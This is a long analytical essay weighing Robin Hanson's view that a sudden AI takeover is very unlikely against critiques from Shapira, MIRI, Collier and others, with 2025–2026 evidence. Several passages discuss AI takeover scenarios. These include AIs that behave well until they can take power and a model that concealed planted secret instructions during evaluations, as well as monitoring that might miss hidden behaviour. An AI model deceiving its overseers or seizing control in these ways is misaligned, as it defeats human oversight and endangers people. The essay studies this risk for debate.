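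But those models usually assume a perfectly rational employer too. Very few economists have modelled an employer who reasons less well than the agent, as people fear will happen with AI. Most models also assume that the employer knows every action the agent could take, which rules out nasty surprises. Slight changes in the assumptions often change the results, and nearly all the models rely on courts to enforce contracts. So we can learn little about very capable AIs from the economics of agency. Hanson is right that it does not support the fear, but it is also only weak evidence against it.

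Hanson imagines a twelve-year-old king or queen choosing advisers, and doubts that the child would do worse by choosing cleverer ones. But Edward V of England was twelve in 1483 when his uncle, whose job was to protect him, took his throne. A clever adviser may well be better for the child on most days, but the child's safety depends on other adults strong enough to stop the adviser. Rents also measure only what an agent takes while doing its job, not what it might do later with the wealth it has saved.

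### Losing influence without a revolt

Hanson accepts that humans might live comfortably while AIs run civilisation. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this comfort would be fragile, since companies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they depend on them. Workers receive about 60% of America's national income and spend much of it, so companies make what workers want. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AIs do the work, most of the income no longer goes to workers, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to listen to its citizens.

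This can happen without any AI planning it. A company that keeps people in charge of decisions loses business to one that does not, and the winners can use their profits to influence laws and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but control a shrinking part of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which AIs outbid them for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities. Even AIs that do exactly what their makers want would not prevent either outcome, because the makers face the same competition.

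Hanson describes much the same drift in wealth but thinks people might accept the milder outcome if the AIs had earned their position fairly. Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to worry anyway: people who have lost most of their influence cannot easily stop the milder outcome from turning into the worse one.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises these scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. The objection has some merit, because mass unemployment could cause unrest or reduce the spending that pays for new AI, and either might slow the process. But the process could still continue, especially if AI companies increasingly sold to one another.

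Hanson hopes that ems, the emulated human brains he describes in his book, would make losing jobs to machines less harmful. This is little comfort to people who live on wages, because an em that works for the cost of its electricity would take their jobs just as surely as any other machine. Also, nobody has yet emulated a human brain.

The economist Myerson (2026), in *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, explains why earlier technology may be a poor guide to the effects of AI. Motors replaced human muscle, but electrical communication made human brains more useful, and many more people came to work with information in large organisations. Myerson thinks this educated middle class may have helped democracy to spread. These "networkers", who could work from home during the pandemic, have the jobs that AI can learn most easily. He fears that AI will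 push people back towards local, physical work and leave fewer people in control of larger organisations. He suggests taxing AI to subsidise education, so that employers' preference for machines does not leave society with less human intelligence.

Hanson says people without work could find meaning in sport, art or study, as rich families often have. But those families usually had political influence as well as free time. An insurance payout would replace a worker's income but not the power to strike.

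## Does a sudden AI takeover need too many unlikely assumptions?

Hanson's estimate for foom, much less than one percent, reflects how many conditions would all have to hold in the same project:

1. An AI finds a way to improve itself that is far faster than any earlier method.
2. The method works on a very wide range of tasks, and the gains continue through many orders of magnitude (factors of ten).
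3. The project keeps the method secret long enough to overtake everyone else.
4. The AI becomes an agent that pursues goals of its own, instead of remaining a tool.
5. Those goals change radically as it grows.
6. Its owners, who test and monitor it heavily because it is so profitable, fail to notice.

Hanson judges these assumptions unlikely mainly because of the history of technology. Advances rarely come in very large jumps, and few techniques improve many abilities at once. Projects seldom keep a powerful technique secret for long. A technique that met all these conditions would be rarer still. Hanson has less history to draw on about whether an AI would become an agent or change its goals, and he says only that neither obviously follows from greater ability.

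The argument is much older than ChatGPT. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated on the blog Overcoming Bias in 2008, and the reading list for Hanson and Hanania's podcast *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion* includes related posts by Hanson from 2011, 2013, 2019 and 2022.

Hanson's Twitter poll is weak evidence that most people worried about AI have foom in mind. His followers don't represent the public, and one reader of the essay suspected that the most popular answer also covered slower takeovers.

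### Multiplying the conditions

Hanson gives no probability for each condition, so the numbers in this table are invented to show how the argument works.

| Assumption | Calculation | Chance of foom |
|---|---|---|
| Six independent conditions, each with a chance of one third | (1/3)⁶ | 0.14% |
| The same, without changed goals | (1/3)⁵ | 0.41% |
| The first has a chance of one third, and each later one is 80% likely given those before it | 1/3 × 0.8⁵ | 11% |
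| The same, without changed goals | 1/3 × 0.8⁴ | 14% |

Dropping a condition makes some difference, but it matters far more whether the conditions are independent. In a comment on Panickssery's link post, Vasco Grilo argued that lumpy advances and broadly useful techniques are closely correlated, because an AI that could improve itself would progress fast.

Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates, pressed the same objection when he debated Hanson in 2024. He argued that if an AI has become vastly more capable and wants something its owners do not, most of the conditions for monitoring to fail are already met. He added that anyone can make a claim look unlikely by splitting it into enough parts. For example, one could make a safe future look unlikely by saying that it requires excellent security at every laboratory, regulators who call a halt at the right moment, and so on. Hanson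 replied that Shapira would have to name the underlying event that makes all the conditions for a takeover happen together.

Rapid self-improvement is the obvious candidate for an assumption that would make the others more likely. It would bring large gains and leave rivals less time to copy the method and owners less time to notice. But it would not obviously give the AI bad goals. And if rapid self-improvement is itself very unlikely, correlation between the assumptions does little to help the doomers. If it has a 1% chance and each of the other assumptions has an 80% chance, the chance of foom is only 0.3%.

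Hanson also thought Shapira's case was circular, because an AI becomes superintelligent only after foom, so its superintelligence cannot explain why its owners missed the early stages. One reader answered that ordinary carelessness could explain why they missed them. In 2023 companies had no good measure of dangerous abilities and nothing that would automatically stop a training run. Hanson replied that firms track their revenue in great detail and would investigate if customers started leaving. The reader did not expect an AI planning a takeover to upset customers first, which seems right.

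Even if Hanson's estimate is correct, it covers only one way AI could cause a disaster. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 0.5% chance of foom, a 6% chance of a slower takeover and a 2% chance of a catastrophic war fought with AI. If at most one of these can happen, the total chance of disaster from these three is 8.5%. Shapira treats Hanson's figure as an estimate of AI doom in general, but the passage in the Quillette essay is only about foom.

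### Trends and mechanisms

Hanson expects AI to change the world quickly once the change begins. In *AI Risk, Again*, he wrote that if past trends continue, the world economy will probably enter a transition sometime in the next few centuries. He thinks AI is the most likely cause. The transition would last about a decade, after which the economy might double every few months, compared with every fifteen years now. If it doubled every three months, it would grow sixteenfold in a year, which takes sixty years at today's rate.

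Hanson doubts that one small part of the world could do this alone. He says large parts of the world took off together in the human, farming and industrial revolutions, and that a decade is plenty of time for ordinary testing to reveal problems with an AI's alignment.

Three past transitions are very few to extrapolate from, and the lesson we draw from them depends on whom we count as part of the world that grew. One critic of the post pointed out that modern humans began as perhaps a few thousand people in East Africa, and the other hominids are gone except for some shared genes. From a Neanderthal's point of view, a small group did take over. In the 2024 debate, Hanson answered a similar comparison by saying that other species could not monitor threats or coordinate against them, whereas people have institutions for both.

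In his written reply, *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* (2023), Shapira questions whether growth trends are the right kind of evidence. To find out whether a 100-megaton bomb dropped on New York would kill everyone on Earth, we would calculate the effects of the explosion, and the fact that no earlier economic change had happened within minutes would be irrelevant. Similarly, he thinks we should ask what a very intelligent machine could do and how it might come to exist.

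Hanson answered that Shapira had no other basis for estimating how fast AI would improve, and was appealing only to uncertainty. Shapira replied that fairly simple programs that could plan almost anything must be possible, and that he saw no reason why the path to the first one should be long. But this doesn't show that the path is short. Shapira is right that trends cannot rule out a new mechanism, but someone who expects foom still needs evidence that the mechanism is near and would work quickly.

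This dispute stems from a disagreement about where human power comes from. The 2008 debate introduced a distinction between engines of improvement, such as natural selection or the human brain, and refinements to those engines, such as writing and science. When Shapira brought it up in 2024, Hanson objected to counting culture as a refinement. He thinks humans pulled ahead of other animals because they could copy and accumulate each other's discoveries. On this view, a single brilliant machine would still depend on innovations from across an economy.

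Shapira thinks culture is mostly brains passing information to each other, and that no amount of it would turn a present-day ape into a scientist. Hanson says growth depends more on how quickly innovations spread than on how quickly people invent them. Shapira replies that even if that is true, a discovery could spread through one large AI almost instantly.

MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), an introduction to the case that AI threatens extinction, gives AlphaGo Zero as an example of a sudden rise in ability. The program went from knowing nothing about the board game Go to playing far better than any human in three days, without studying human games. But Go has exact rules and a program can practise against itself as often as needed, while most scientific research involves experiments that take time. MIRI accepts that a civilisation thinking 10,000 times faster than ours would not necessarily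 develop technology 10,000 times faster, but expects a very capable AI to find ways to manage with fewer tests.

### Do the goals have to change?

A change in the AI's goals seems to be the least necessary of the assumptions Hanson lists. A commenter on the forum LessWrong pointed out that an AI could have the wrong goals before it became powerful and would then only have to keep them.

Hanson includes the change because he assumes that makers and customers have already roughly chosen the AI's values. Another commenter called this the critical disagreement and doubted that anyone can choose an AI's values even roughly with present technology. A third thought GPT-4 showed that people could, because training on human ratings had made it behave much more as they wanted than the raw model did.

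MIRI argues that good behaviour does not prove that an AI has the goals its developers intended. Developers adjust a neural network until its outputs score well, but they do not write its goals, and several different goals can produce the same outputs. MIRI compares this with evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants. People ended up with a taste for sweet and fatty food, which helped them until they learned to make junk food. Developers therefore have to decide what an AI should pursue (outer alignment) and get it to pursue that (inner alignment). MIRI considers the second problem more fundamental.

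Hanson concedes that AIs may act strangely in unusual situations and deceive people when they can get away with it. He says the same is true of humans, so we test them in unusual situations and watch them more closely when circumstances change. MIRI replies that you cannot watch someone play a board game and learn from it whether they would abuse great power, especially if they know you are watching. An AI that wanted power would have reason to behave well until it could take power.

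Comparing AIs with humans is reasonable when people can understand and overrule the AIs. An employer who misjudges an employee can usually call the police. The comparison is much less reassuring if an AI's plans are too complicated for anyone to check and nobody could stop it after a mistake.

MIRI also thinks Hanson's doubts about agency are misplaced, because an AI has to notice obstacles and keep changing its plans to finish a long and difficult project. That behaviour is goal-directed whether or not the AI has anything like human desires. The chess program Stockfish has no feelings about its opponent, but it consistently chooses moves that help it win. Companies have a strong reason to build agents because customers want AIs that can finish long projects.

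### Does doom need a sudden jump?

Much of this would matter less if the argument for disaster did not depend on foom. Clara Collier argued that it does in *More Was Possible* (2025), her Asterisk magazine review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Yudkowsky and Soares say humanity gets only one chance to align a superintelligence. Collier replied that if progress is continuous, people can learn from weaker AIs and will have more than one chance. She reports that Yudkowsky, responding to an earlier version of the review, denied that his arguments depend on a fast takeoff.

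Max Harms of MIRI defended the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). Harms points out that the AI in the book's fictional takeover cannot improve itself much until it has won. He compares the situation to an asteroid heading for Earth. Experience from earlier space missions would help people deflect it, but people would still get only one attempt. He also thinks that several AIs might become superhuman at about the same time, and that continuous progress can be very fast.

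Collier then conceded in the comments that she had overstated the book's position. But she still thought its story required a radical break between the dangerous AI and earlier ones, because the fictional AI acquires overnight the ability and desire to escape. A reader objected that earlier versions probably had the same thoughts but were too weak to act on them.

Her better argument is that no single level of intelligence makes an AI able to take over the world. Biologists had told her that the bioengineering in AI takeover stories would need many slow experiments. There may be a wide range of AIs that outperform human experts but could not defeat humanity alone, and what happens while AIs are in that range depends on how people respond.

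Collier disputes the claim that doom is certain, but she agrees that its chance is unacceptably high. So gradual progress improves people's chances without making them safe. One commenter on *The Problem* thought that three years of working with AIs of nearly human ability would make a takeover about three times less likely. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% without an aggressive response from governments. As a rough illustration, a third of that is still about 30%, far above Hanson's estimate for foom.

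### The conditions in 2025 and 2026

Recent evidence about self-improvement counts against Hanson. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. OpenAI quotes its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the rise of machine intelligence, including the potential for recursive self-improvement, calls for "extreme caution." But faster research by people and AIs together still falls short of one AI discovering a method that puts it far ahead of everyone else.

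The best test case for the size and breadth of the gains is Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic considered this model so good at hacking that it first gave it only to selected organisations. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one index. Most of the tests measure how well a model can exploit weaknesses in software. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to thirteen months.

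Epoch AI could not tell whether Mythos Preview was much better at finding software weaknesses, because companies had also spent far more looking for them. In curl, which is heavily checked software, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Its successor, Mythos 5, was only modestly better on the cyber tests.

Britain's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, likewise called the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, saw no break in the trend after accounting for the model's greater size, though he thought the renewed ability to build larger models was effectively a break in itself. So progress can be lumpy enough to cause alarm, but a jump of seven months is tiny compared with the many orders of magnitude of improvement that foom involves. On this condition, the evidence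 mostly favours Hanson.

The evidence also supports Hanson on secrecy. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead of the same trend, so Anthropic's lead was only four or five months of ordinary progress. A lead that short would protect a company from its rivals only if the AI could do something decisive within a few months.

Agency is much more common than Hanson expected. Companies now deliberately build and sell AI agents, and the AI Security Institute tests them on simulated computer networks, where they must plan and carry out a whole attack by themselves. Epoch AI reports that Mythos Preview completed one of the hardest of these attacks in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed each time.

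The evidence on goals is more mixed. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning users, and it also began giving harmful and hostile answers to unrelated questions. A small change in training can therefore alter an AI's behaviour in ways nobody intended. But the change came from the researchers' training rather than from the AI becoming more capable, so the study supports the general worry about wrong goals better than Hanson's version of it.

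As for owners failing to notice, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) supports Hanson's expectation that owners will watch their AIs. It describes isolated environments for research models, alignment tests and close monitoring from training to release. It is less clear whether owners would catch an AI that was hiding something. MIRI cites an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers gave a model secret instructions during training, and the model concealed them during later evaluations. The experiment shows that tests can miss hidden behaviour, but not how often such behaviour arises by accident, because the researchers planted the secret.

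### Waiting for concrete problems

Hanson advises waiting. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in 2019, he argued that people will know more about the problem later, and that resources they use on it now are not available for anything else. He has compared the present with the year 1500, when nobody could have done much to control the organisations and weapons of the twentieth century. He also fears that acting too early could do harm, and says that rules inspired by nightmares about nuclear power have blocked most of its potential for seventy years.

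Shapira thinks the comparison with 1500 leaves out the most important difference. People then did not expect to build something within a decade or two that might kill everyone if they failed to control it.

Waiting also requires a warning sign that comes early enough to act on. Hanson told Shapira that he would watch how quickly AI takes over jobs and how much revenue the companies supplying it bring in. He thought it "not at all crazy" that humans might still be better at some jobs in 2100. Shapira replied that if tigers had noticed the Industrial Revolution in the late 1700s, they would have had a few decades to respond, but a species takes hundreds of thousands of years to adapt.

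Humans can respond much faster than tigers, so the comparison is exaggerated. But job losses look like a poor warning sign. In April 2026, when AI had replaced only a small share of workers, Anthropic was already restricting a model because of its hacking ability. An AI used mainly inside a laboratory might become dangerous with even less effect on employment.

MIRI says that a "wait and see" approach is "probably not survivable", because nobody can predict where the point of no return lies. It wants governments to prepare an "off switch" now by tracking the relevant hardware, confining advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites and agreeing on how to order a shutdown. MIRI argues that the off switch would also help with smaller accidents, so it would have some value even if Hanson is right about foom. The restrictions would also have drawbacks, and Hanson's example of nuclear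 power gives some reason to doubt that governments would keep them light.

Hanson's advice is sound for most technologies, because enough people survive the early failures to learn from them. Harms accepts that people could learn something from a weak AI that tried to take over and failed. But they would still have no experience with an AI strong enough to succeed, and if the first such AI had the wrong goals, they would not get to try again.
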